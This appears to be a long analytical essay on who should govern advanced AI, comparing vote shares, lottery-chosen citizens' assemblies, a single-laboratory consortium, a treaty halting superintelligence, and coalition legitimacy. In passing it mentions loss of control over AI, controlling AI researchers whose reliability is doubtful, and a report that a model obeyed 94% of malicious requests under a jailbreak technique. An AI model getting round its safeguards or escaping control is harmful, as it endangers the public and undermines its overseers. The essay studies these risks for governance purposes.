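A country that could copy its citizens could soon outvote the rest of the world. A country with 1% of the world's population has about 83 million people, and would need roughly 8.2 billion to outvote everyone else. If it could double its number of digital citizens every month, it would have a majority in seven months. If the country running Amodei's imagined data centre of 100 million geniuses gave them the vote, they would have more votes than Germany.

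Forethought proposes fixing each country's share of the votes before any of this can happen. India would keep 17.8% no matter how many digital citizens other countries created, so no country would gain votes by making copies. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares may come to bear little relation to where people live. This would happen even without digital minds. The UN expects China's population to fall to about 633 million by 2100, roughly 6% of the world's, but China would still have 17% of the votes.

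A treaty could instead revise the shares every ten years and limit how much each one could change. The shares would then keep up with ordinary demographic change, and rapidly copying digital minds would be much less useful, though a country could still gain votes slowly by growing faster than the rest. Fixed shares would keep a government from gaining votes by deciding that digital minds deserve them, but would not settle whether they do.

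### An assembly chosen by lot

*Sortition* means selecting decision-makers by lottery instead of electing them. Writing in Fortune with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore made an early case for using it to govern AI worldwide (Landemore, 2023). Landemore and Tang returned to the idea in September 2026, days after Amodei called for slower AI development. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

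Organisers have tried a worldwide lottery once, for a 2021 assembly on climate change. They drew 100 points on a map, with more populous places more likely to be chosen, and asked local groups to approach people near each point. A second draw picked 100 members who roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and other traits.

An assembly of 1,000 people drawn this way would have about 178 Indians, 170 Chinese and 42 Americans. Population voting would give the same proportions, but here each member would vote as an individual, so no government would control a block of votes. Nearly half of the UN's member states have fewer than 8.3 million people, so each of them would expect less than one seat. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* describes such bodies as "lossy representations" of the public, using a computer science term for compression that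 loses detail.

The size of the assembly also affects how often it misrepresents the public's view. Suppose 45% of humanity would favour the pause. A random assembly of 100 people would have a majority for it about 13% of the time, while one of 1,000 people would have a majority for it less than 0.1% of the time. This calculation leaves out deliberation, which is supposed to change members' minds, so even a large assembly could reach a different conclusion from the public for good reasons.

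Landemore and Tang argue for the assembly on the grounds that it could help rivals trust one another. They compare the AI race to the *stag hunt* in game theory. Hunters who all stay at their posts can catch a stag, which feeds everyone for days, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. The stag stands for frontier AI development that is slow enough to make safe, and the hare for a temporary lead over rivals.

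Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each government, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A government should then slow down if it thinks the chance that its rivals will do the same is above 60%. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it will race, even though it would prefer the shared slowdown. Anything that credibly raises its estimate above 60% could change its decision without coercion.

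Landemore and Tang think the players need verification and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who would help with verification. But the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' findings might not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that answered to neither companies nor governments might be more credible.

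The argument fails if a government would race even if it were sure everyone else had slowed down. If the value of racing against rivals who have paused rises from 6 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a trustworthy witness only assures a government that it can race unopposed. Landemore and Tang reply in effect that the lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including the leader. That is persuasive if governments take the danger of losing control seriously, but less so for a government that expects AGI to give it permanent dominance and thinks it can keep the AI under control.

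### What the members would decide, and on whose advice

The members would be ordinary people, most of whom could not tell from a company's test results whether its model was dangerous. An August 2026 post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it should bear, but less suited to diagnosing an urgent technical incident, partly because they are slow. On this view, the assembly might decide how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable, but it should not vote on individual training runs. Evaluators would estimate whether a given run exceeded the acceptable risk.

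That division would leave a lot of power with the evaluators, and Michigan has already had trouble with something similar. In 2018 its voters gave a commission chosen largely by lot the final say over electoral district boundaries. Bagenstos (2026), in *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, considers the commission's first round an overall success. Most of the commissioners were political outsiders, and their maps scored exceptionally well on fairness between the parties.

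But a federal court struck down several districts around Detroit as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders. The commission's voting-rights experts had wrongly told it to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35% and 45%, and the commissioners complied against their own judgment and over the strong objections of Detroit residents. The rules kept out party insiders but did nothing comparable to restrain experts, and the commission hired only one outside voting-rights lawyer. Bagenstos helped draft those rules, so his account of their weakness is more convincing, though he may also be generous about the overall result.

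A world assembly on AI would be more exposed to this problem. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies hold much of the evidence. Excluding company employees from the assembly would help little if its only expert advice came from their colleagues. The assembly would need advisers who disagree with one another and who each have enough access to the evidence to check the others' claims.

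Keeping the body independent of governments would be just as difficult. The organisers could not recruit people in China without at least the tacit consent of its government, which could pressure members or their families. Secret ballots would help, but members would also need to be able to speak freely in discussions.

### How an assembly's decisions would bind anyone

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published seven weeks before the essay with Tang, describes a more gradual process for writing a global AI constitution. AI companies would begin by asking their users what they want AI to do and never to do. This could produce a draft within months, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would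 follow, ideally combined with referendums. A final global assembly, with the UN as its natural convener, could ratify, amend or replace the text.

Parts of this have already worked on a smaller scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to train a model that was less biased in some areas than the company's standard model. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in online deliberations that Meta organised about harassment in virtual reality. In both cases, companies chose the questions and were free to ignore the answers. Landemore accepts that a text based on input from chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an Economist investigation that found that the values in AI models' answers are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries studied. Using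 models to summarise the world's opinions could therefore distort them.

The finished constitution would bind countries the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and breaking it would damage a country's reputation. Landemore adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential arrangements for chips or compute.

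Losing access to chips would hurt, but the assembly would have no chips to withhold. It would depend on the governments and companies that control the supply, most of which are American or allied with the United States. It could help them put pressure on Brazil, but it would have much more trouble getting them to pressure the US government. The Universal Declaration also took decades to gain its influence, as Landemore acknowledges, while the company in our example might finish its training run in a few months.

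An earlier proposal would have given an assembly direct legal power, but over only one company. In a 2024 piece for Democracy Without Borders, Landemore recalls that she and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed having a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. A board can tell its company to stop a training run. Michigan's commission also had real authority, because voters had written it into the state constitution and courts would uphold it, but there is no world constitution that could give a global assembly the same authority.

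For now, global assemblies only advise. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in New York in September 2024, backed by Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* (2025). Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance, including the UN's Global Dialogue, itself a forum for discussion.

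### MAGIC: one permitted developer

A body can govern AI worldwide without giving every country a share of control. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Every country that signed would ban training runs above a set size on its territory, with a suggested limit of 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. Cloud-computing companies would block larger runs, and members would track advanced chips and restrict their export to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

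MAGIC's researchers would work slowly. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and try to rebuild those abilities in systems whose workings they understood. They would move on to more capable systems only after proving the previous ones safe. The facility would be cut off from the internet and located in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Its first products would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which members could share at almost no cost.

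Hausenloy and colleagues want all countries to be able to join, because a moratorium works better with more members and because countries outside the race would gain some influence over it. But they recognise that letting more people into the laboratory makes it less secure, so they propose broad participation in the moratorium and narrow participation in the most advanced research. A country could therefore give up the right to build advanced AI without having any of its own scientists in the only laboratory still building it.

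How it is governed would then depend on its voting rule, which the proposal does not specify. A related paper from the same month, *Taking control* (2023), promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI but would delay innovation until "world leaders and AI experts" judge it safe and beneficial. It matters a great deal whether "world leaders" means the leaders of 193 countries or of two. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether their plan is politically feasible. They imagine it starting with national bans in the United States and a small group of other countries, followed by a treaty. MAGIC's first rules would therefore probably come from a coalition.

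### An agreement to postpone superintelligence

By 2025 some researchers wanted nobody, not even an international project, to build superintelligence yet. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out how governments could enforce such a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone.

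Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model they counted as near the frontier in 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

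To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and put inspectors wherever many were kept. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running constantly at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations but only about a week to perform 10^22. Under this rule alone, someone could therefore still complete some runs that needed approval without being monitored.

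The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over two years and would fall within the limit. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues would rather stop research into better algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

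The United States and China, which have about 21% of the world's population, would lead the agreement and be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. With only two members, each would in effect have a veto. The Council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, but Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must consent to a change, so that the agreement stays flexible. They hope nearly every other country will sign. Reluctant countries might face economic sanctions, and a country caught working towards superintelligence might face unspecified measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its efforts. Countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia would have to accept limits on their chips and researchers without a seat on the Council that set those limits.

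Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of such an agreement. The world would go without useful AI, possibly for decades, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues still think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They admit that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

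Timing may be a more serious problem than Scher and colleagues expected. Their limits apply to training and are meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research. They accept that if such models already exist, governments would also have to control how people use them, which would require more invasive measures. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, an agreement that restricted only new training would be much weaker now than when they proposed it.

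It would also be temporary. One condition they suggest for lifting the restrictions is a cautious AI project under global monitoring. By default, the United States and China would then decide who votes in that project.

### What it would take to pause one run

To pause the American company's training run, a global body would first have to find out about it. The agreement to postpone superintelligence has the most detailed plan for detecting training runs, with inspectors at data centres and a record of where the chips are. A General Assembly for AI or a citizens' assembly would have to use that system or build its own. It would also need to judge the danger without relying on the company's experts, and none of the designs includes a plan for who would train and pay enough independent ones.

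The decision would have to come quickly. A citizens' assembly might deliberate for three months, and in the fastest intelligence explosion considered earlier, AI would become about ninety times as capable in that time. Members could agree in advance on the danger signs that would trigger a pause. A small technical body could then order a pause immediately, and the assembly or the member states could decide later whether to lift it. But somebody would have to appoint the technical body and be able to dismiss it, which would reopen the argument over how to allocate votes.

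The company would then have to obey. If it refused, only the American government could readily make it stop, and that government might want the training run to continue. The General Assembly could pass a resolution, and a citizens' assembly could damage America's reputation. MAGIC relies on every member to enforce the moratorium at home. Members of the agreement to postpone superintelligence could threaten a small country with sanctions, but against the United States they would rely mainly on China. Each design therefore needs the United States to accept, before anyone knows which run will be in dispute, that a majority of foreigners may overrule it.

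## Which arrangement has the better claim to legitimacy?

A body has *legitimacy* if it has the right to make decisions that other people must live with. Social scientists also use the word to mean that people accept a body's authority, which is easier to measure. A body can have one without the other. For example, a project that paid every government well might win acceptance everywhere without having any right to decide the future of those governments' citizens.

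Even Forethought grants that a UN-led project would be more legitimate, so the disagreement is about how big the difference is and how much it should count.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

AGI would affect everyone, so it seems that everyone should have a say in it. This reasoning relies on what political philosophers call the *all-affected principle*. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray state it as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, and trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern form in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed problems with it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously,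 that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them, and Dahl wondered whether there was some wisdom in this.

Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people should make decisions together when they deal with each other often, deeply and on many matters. Living near one another used to be a rough sign of such dealings, but states and companies can now greatly affect people far away, so Goodin would extend the vote to those people. His argument applies especially well to a project that could automate most work and disarm foreign armies.

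The standard objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a rejected suitor may be deeply affected by someone's choice of whom to marry but should have no vote on it. Defenders reply that the principle applies only within the limits of other people's rights. An AI company might then claim a right to use its own chips and staff as it likes, but nobody has a right to expose strangers to a serious risk of death.

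Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, objects more generally that no single principle settles who should decide. In her view, democracy is a family of institutions that we adopt because, in the right circumstances, they serve values such as equality, stability and respect for rights. The interests of affected people usually help determine how a decision should be made and what the decision-makers must consider, but only sometimes who should decide. As an Italian living in Britain, she felt more wronged by her exclusion from the Brexit referendum than from the 2016 US presidential election, although she thought the American result mattered more to her. Britain was changing the terms on which long-term EU residents had moved there and could easily have let them vote, whereas giving the whole world a vote for the American president would be unworkable.

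A coalition could use this distinction to defend taking outsiders' interests into account without giving them votes, as MacAskill's plan tries to do. But nobody could escape a project that dominated the world, whereas a rejected suitor can marry someone else. Gray argues in the same volume that people should have influence over those who hold power over them, and not just over particular decisions, because one party can be at another's mercy before any decision is made. On that view, outsiders have a claim as soon as the project could dominate them, even if it never does.

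Some philosophers prefer the narrower *all-subjected principle*, which holds that only people bound by a rule should have a say in making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* illustrates the difference with a country that does not belong to the World Trade Organization. The country is not subject to the organisation's rules, but it is still affected by the tariff system the organisation regulates.

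This rule applies differently to the two coalition designs. MacAskill's project would penalise non-members that broke its training limit, so they would be subject to its rules. Amodei's coalition would mostly refuse to supply its adversaries with chips. Valentini points out that someone may use force to keep a stranger out of her flat without giving him a vote, and withholding one's own chips seems closer to that. So MacAskill's plan is more generous to outsiders but also needs their consent more, because it claims authority over what they do with their own computers.

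A world parliament faces a serious objection. Song argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that states should define the boundaries of democracy, and that other principles for drawing them pay too little attention to the conditions democracy depends on. Voters who share no press, courts or party system may find it hard to hold anyone to account. The objection counts for less in a comparison with the coalition, because Japan, Germany and New Zealand don't share those things either.

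If people get a vote because a decision affects them, it is also not obvious why their votes should be equal. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* raises this problem, and adds that the principle excludes people as well as including them. Someone with a great deal at stake might deserve several votes, while someone with little at stake would lose theirs. Governments would then argue over whether Americans, who have invested the most, have more at stake than people in countries that could not cope with an engineered epidemic. Equal votes would at least avoid the need to measure how much each person has at stake.

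### Ryan's case against a closed coalition

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Jordan Ryan, June 2026) applies the case for inclusion to AI, in response to Amodei's proposal for a coalition. Ryan accepts much of what Amodei wants. He welcomes the call for governments to be able to block dangerous models, and agrees that AI may change international security more than nuclear weapons did. But he objects that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons while leaving out the institutions of the nuclear age.

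He starts with the dangers Amodei himself lists. A biological weapon designed with AI, or a loss of control over AI, would threaten people both inside and outside the coalition. Poorer countries may be the most exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their infrastructure has weak cyber defences, and their economies rely on a few digital platforms. Yet Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition might choose to hand out.

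Ryan then argues that rules work only if countries cooperate with them. Inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition distrusts, and governments expected to comply must have had some say in the rules. He points out that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the IAEA's inspections were meant for rivals as well as friends. He acknowledges that inspection can fail. In 2001 the United States abandoned decade-long negotiations on verifying the ban on biological weapons. He takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early.

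Ryan's last argument is that a coalition that claims authority because its members are democratic weakens that claim when it sets up rules meant to exclude others. In his view, democracies have standing to write international rules only if other countries can help write them.

He proposes that the UN General Assembly start a process for verifying frontier AI before the next big advance, drawing on arms control experience. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting testing standards. A body with wider backing than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

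Ryan's argument supports a global regulator. He does not ask for every country to share control of an AI project, and the dangers he describes wouldn't justify that by themselves. People in Lagos and London have an equal interest in whether a model can help make a pathogen, which is a good reason for both to have a say in testing and release. It is a weaker reason for both to vote on which company gets a contract. A coalition could in principle build the AI while a global body decided whether it was safe to release. If the project became a world government, though, Ryan's argument would extend to nearly everything it did.

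The claim about compliance is partly empirical, and the nuclear precedent supports only some of it. The non-proliferation treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members, yet nearly every country joined. Very unequal rules can therefore attract wide participation. But those countries chose to sign, and they received promises in return, including help with civilian nuclear power. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory, and built a bomb. So governments may accept fewer rights than others if they have a real chance to bargain, but an invitation to comment on a finished plan would probably not be enough. Lazar and Pascal (2024) similarly argue in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* that companies that ask the public for input still set the agenda and decide where input is welcome.

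Ryan's charge that a coalition weakens its own authority is more damaging to MacAskill's plan than to Amodei's, although he wrote it about Amodei's. In a tradition going back to Immanuel Kant, world politics is democratic so long as each state is, because citizens take part through their own governments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this leaves out much of the world's population, because only about half of states are democratic. MacAskill's choice of founders also leaves out most democracies, including France, Brazil and Ghana. He may have good practical reasons for this choice, but they don't give a voter in Ghana a democratic reason to accept the result. Ghana could at least join Amodei's coalition if it met the standards.

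### Eight orders of magnitude, then one

MacAskill and Hadshar think the coalition's lack of representation matters less than it seems. Leaving aside what the United States would accept, they argue that most of the gain from democracy comes well before everyone is included. In their calculation, published by Forethought, going from a single ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only one.

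The numbers hold up with the actual founders. On UN projections for 2026, the nine countries have about 770 million people.

| Who is represented | People | Share of humanity | Orders of magnitude above one ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | almost none | 0 |
| The United States | 349 million | 4.2% | 8.5 |
| The nine founders | about 770 million | 9.3% | 8.9 |
| Everyone | 8.3 billion | 100% | 9.9 |

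On this scale, a coalition with 9% of the world's people gets 90% of the way from a dictatorship to a world democracy. But the same scale makes the coalition look barely worth having, because moving from an American project to the nine founders gains only about a third of an order of magnitude, while moving from the nine founders to everyone gains three times as much. Anyone who dismisses the step to a global body as small should also dismiss the step from an American project to a coalition. MacAskill and Hadshar have better reasons for wanting a coalition, mainly that several governments can restrain one another.

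Counting in this way assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of people represented is worth the same. Replacing a dictator with a junta of eleven would then be worth about as much as adding the 7.5 billion people outside the coalition. Whether that is absurd depends on what representation is meant to achieve.

MacAskill and Hadshar mean it to measure moral diversity. In a note to *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), their forum post making the same argument, they explain that a wide range of moral views makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful, and allows compromise between them. But diversity has diminishing returns. Suppose one person in a million holds an unusual moral view, and these people are spread evenly around the world. A random group of 5 million people, about the population of New Zealand, would include at least one of them more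 than 99% of the time, so a project representing only New Zealand would do nearly as well as one representing everybody.

Moral views are not spread evenly across countries, however. None of the nine founders is in Africa or Latin America, and none has a Muslim or Hindu majority. Replacing Canada, Australia and New Zealand with Kenya would reduce the number of people represented but almost certainly increase the diversity of moral views. The project's board would also consist of government representatives, who are unlikely to hear an unusual view held by a few hundred citizens. If we count governments rather than people, the step to a global body is the bigger one, because going from one government to nine gains slightly less than one order of magnitude and going from nine to the UN's 193 gains 1.3.

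An order-of-magnitude scale is plainly the wrong measure of fairness. When a country where only men can vote gives the vote to women, its electorate grows by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, but hardly anyone would call that a minor improvement. Each excluded person has a complaint, and that complaint is no weaker because many others share it. If we count people one by one, the coalition goes 9% of the way to including everyone.

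Protection from abuse depends on who can stop whom. In a deliberately simple model, MacAskill and Hadshar suppose that each democratic leader has a 20% chance of authoritarian impulses, and that four leaders would have to conspire to make the project autocratic. The chance that all four are willing is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This chance depends on the voting rule, not on how many citizens each leader represents. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States can make ordinary decisions alone, so for those the chance is still 20%.

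The model also treats the leaders as independent of one another, but authoritarian politics tends to spread. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an authoritarian wave that raises each leader's probability to 60%, with a lower probability otherwise that keeps the average at 20%. The chance that all four are willing is then about 1.3%, eight times the model's figure. That is still far below the 20% chance for a single leader, so the case for having several governments holds, but the model's figure is too low.

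Giving the vote to more people inside the coalition does little to protect people outside it. Britain and the Netherlands had elected parliaments while they ruled colonies whose inhabitants could not vote for them. Voters can punish a government for abusing them, but they punish it much less reliably for abusing foreigners.

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that neither arrangement would represent most beings who matter morally, because most are future people, animals or digital minds. This is probably true, but it undermines their comparison of how many people each arrangement represents. If those people are a negligible share of everyone who matters under any arrangement, the eight orders of magnitude between a dictator and a coalition are as negligible as the one between a coalition and a world parliament. Their argument then rests on the reasonable belief that a dictatorship would be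 much worse than either democratic arrangement. That is a reason to avoid a dictatorship, but it doesn't show that the 7.5 billion people outside the coalition have only a slight claim to be included.

### What the 24-country survey measured

MacAskill and Hadshar's most controversial argument is that a global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. They write that 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

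The survey is real, but its publisher, Pew Research Center, reports a different number. *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports that a median of 31% across all 24 countries supported rule by a strong leader or the military, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Pew interviewed nearly 31,000 adults in early 2023. It asked separately about military rule and about a system where a "strong leader can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts", and counted anyone who thought at least one of them would be a good way to govern their own country.

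Pew weighted the answers within each country to match its adult population. It then took the median of the 24 national results, so India counted for no more than Sweden. MacAskill and Hadshar probably weighted the countries by population instead. Balachandran's *85% of Indians surveyed by Pew Research Centre backed authoritarianism* lists more of the national results: 77% in Indonesia, 71% in Mexico, 67% in Kenya, 66% in South Africa, 57% in Brazil and 32% in the United States. Those six countries and India have nearly three quarters of the 24 countries' combined population. If the other seventeen averaged between 30% and 40%, the figure for all 24 would be between 61% and 64%.

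The 64% figure is plausible, but it depends heavily on India. Without India, the same calculation gives between 44% and 49%. The figure of 31% appears twice by coincidence, as Pew's median for all the countries and as MacAskill and Hadshar's figure for likely members. Their note lists only 22 of the countries, omitting the United States and Australia, which may be a slip in copying Pew's description of its methods.

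The appropriate average depends on how the global body would allocate votes. Weighting by population makes sense if countries would get votes in proportion to their populations. If each state had one vote, Pew's median would be more informative, and it shows that in at least half of the countries no more than about 31% of people supported either system. Neither figure represents the whole world, because the survey leaves out clear autocracies, as the political analysis website Re: Russia notes, and so has no data on public opinion in China.

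The bigger difficulty is drawing a conclusion about AGI from these answers, because Pew asked people how their own country should be governed. Someone in India who would like a strong Indian leader might be horrified by a strong American or Chinese leader with superintelligence, and might insist on checks for that reason. Many people also approved of several systems at once. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* found that majorities in every country, including India, thought representative democracy was a good way to govern, with a median of 77%. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, almost nobody suggested replacing it.

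The answers also seem to depend on wording. The Jerusalem Post reported a survey that asked about army rule and about a leader who does not bother with parliament or elections. Kenyans were less likely than Americans to approve of either, whereas in Pew's results support for authoritarian systems was about twice as high in Kenya as in the United States. A country's place in such a ranking is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether its people should have a say.

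Using the survey to decide who gets a say would also exclude people whom nobody wants to exclude. Pew Research Center found that 47% of Britons with below-median incomes supported an authoritarian system, compared with 27% of those with higher incomes. In the United States, 38% of adults under 30 did, compared with 26% of those aged 65 or over. These results don't justify taking the vote away from poor Britons or young Americans. Among countries, about half of the others surveyed showed less support for a strong leader than the United States, which would hold 52% of MacAskill's project.

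However, support for authoritarian systems was higher where fewer people thought it important that opposition parties could operate freely, so the answers are not just noise. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world* quotes an Economist analysis of a different survey, which found a big rise in support for strongmen in flawed democracies and little change in the freest countries. Publics in some large countries might therefore resist less if their leaders tried to use a global project for authoritarian ends.

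The survey evidence only weakly supports MacAskill and Hadshar's conclusion. Their stronger argument is that autocratic governments would cast many of the votes in any body that included all states. That would make the body less legitimate as well as less safe. An assembly chosen by lot would largely avoid this problem if its members could speak freely.

### Who counts as a democracy?

If the reason for preferring a coalition is to exclude autocracies, someone has to decide which governments are autocratic. MacAskill and Hadshar rely on the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems. They name eight likely members, all the founders except New Zealand, and report that V-Dem classes all eight as democracies.

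Such ratings are less straightforward for countries near the line. In 2021 V-Dem reclassified India as an electoral autocracy, a country whose elections are not free and fair enough for it to count as a democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit continued to call it a flawed democracy, so whether nearly a fifth of humanity counted as living in a democracy depended on the rater. If a coalition's members made the decision themselves, they would be tempted to judge friends more leniently than rivals. NATO's founding treaty refers to democracy, but its founders in 1949 included Portugal, then a dictatorship.

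A group cannot vote on who belongs to it until someone has decided who may vote, a difficulty philosophers call the boundary problem. The founders of a coalition have to choose themselves. A body of all states mostly avoids the problem by admitting every state, although it still has to decide what counts as one. Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people, has no seat at the UN, and it would not be a founder of MacAskill's project either.

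Democracy ratings also change, and neither coalition design has a rule for a member that stops being a democracy. The draft treaty for Forethought's preferred project lets members reject an applicant by a two-thirds vote, but it has no procedure for expelling a founder. Members could try to add one by amendment, which also takes a two-thirds vote. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any amendment aimed at itself on its own, but a small founder such as New Zealand could not.

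The European Union shows how hard it is to discipline a member that becomes less democratic, even with a rule in place. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for serious breaches of its democratic values, but all the other members must first agree that the breach exists. When EU institutions began proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, each government promised to protect the other, and neither country lost its vote. Coups are easier to deal with than an elected government's gradual takeover of the courts and the press, because a coup gives other members an obvious moment to act. The Organization of American States, for example, suspended Honduras within days of its coup in 2009.

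A coalition could let an independent court judge whether a member is still a democracy, and agree in advance that a country loses its vote if the court rules against it. The court would have to work faster than V-Dem, which publishes its ratings once a year, because an intelligence explosion might be over before the next report. Suspending a member's vote would also do little to restrain it if it physically held the AI. If American democracy failed, the other members would need the kill switches and the divided key far more than a procedure for expelling the United States.

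## Which arrangement would be safer?

A coalition of democracies could be the better choice, even with a weaker claim to legitimacy than a global body, if it made a catastrophe much less likely. Supporters say a coalition would put democracies far enough ahead to develop AI carefully. Critics say shutting China out would start the race that makes AI dangerous. The two arrangements also differ in how well they would prevent one government from seizing power, and in how slow or poor their decisions might be.

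### What a lead is for

In a plan written for Forethought, MacAskill ranks a monopoly on AGI development, even a short one, as the second most important feature of an international project, after political feasibility. He argues that a developer with no close rival could pause for a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion, ban the most dangerous uses of AI, and guard its model weights more easily.

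MacAskill thinks a pause is most useful once AI systems can do safety research themselves. If a project ran the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, a three-month pause would give them 25,000 researcher-years to study the current system before anyone built a stronger one. Those researchers would be AIs whose own reliability was in question, but he thinks people could control them, or simply pay them, as long as they stayed near human level, and a pause would keep them there.

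A coalition would pool resources to lengthen its lead over China, but America's partners have few chips to contribute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Even if every other country joined the coalition and contributed all its compute, the American total would rise by only a quarter. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so that increase equals about three months of growth. The partners' money could help more. If it funded a training run three times larger than planned, and the largest runs grow at the same pace as capacity, that run would come about 14 months early. The partners' more valuable contribution is their control over the supply of chipmaking equipment, which they can use to slow China down.

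A lead over China gives American companies room to slow down only if they also stop racing one another. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the model scored 55 on a capability index, behind only Anthropic's best model at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI and Google were level at 53. An American company that paused alone would have had to worry about domestic rivals as well as a Chinese one. Intelsat for AGI would address this by combining frontier training in one project. Amodei's coalition would leave the companies competing unless they agreed to the common limits he proposed in September.

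### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for denying chips to China by describing two possible worlds. In the first, the United States stops China from smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China cannot match an American breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes stay open and China trails by only a few months. Chinese companies then sell cheap, good-enough AI around the world, and democracies gain no security advantage from developing the technology first.

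Anthropic argues that the second world would also be less safe. Companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

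These figures are a good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that a longer American lead would make American companies more careful. In Anthropic's first scenario, nobody slows down, and American companies keep releasing much stronger models while democracies use the extra time to write rules, sell their technology abroad and strengthen their cyber operations. Four months after Anthropic published that scenario, Amodei proposed using the lead to slow down.

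In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes Anthropic's scenarios. He points out that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to transform economies and armies. If AI does the same, the next two years are less decisive than Anthropic thinks, and the long-term drawbacks of chip controls, such as pushing China to build its own chip industry, matter more.

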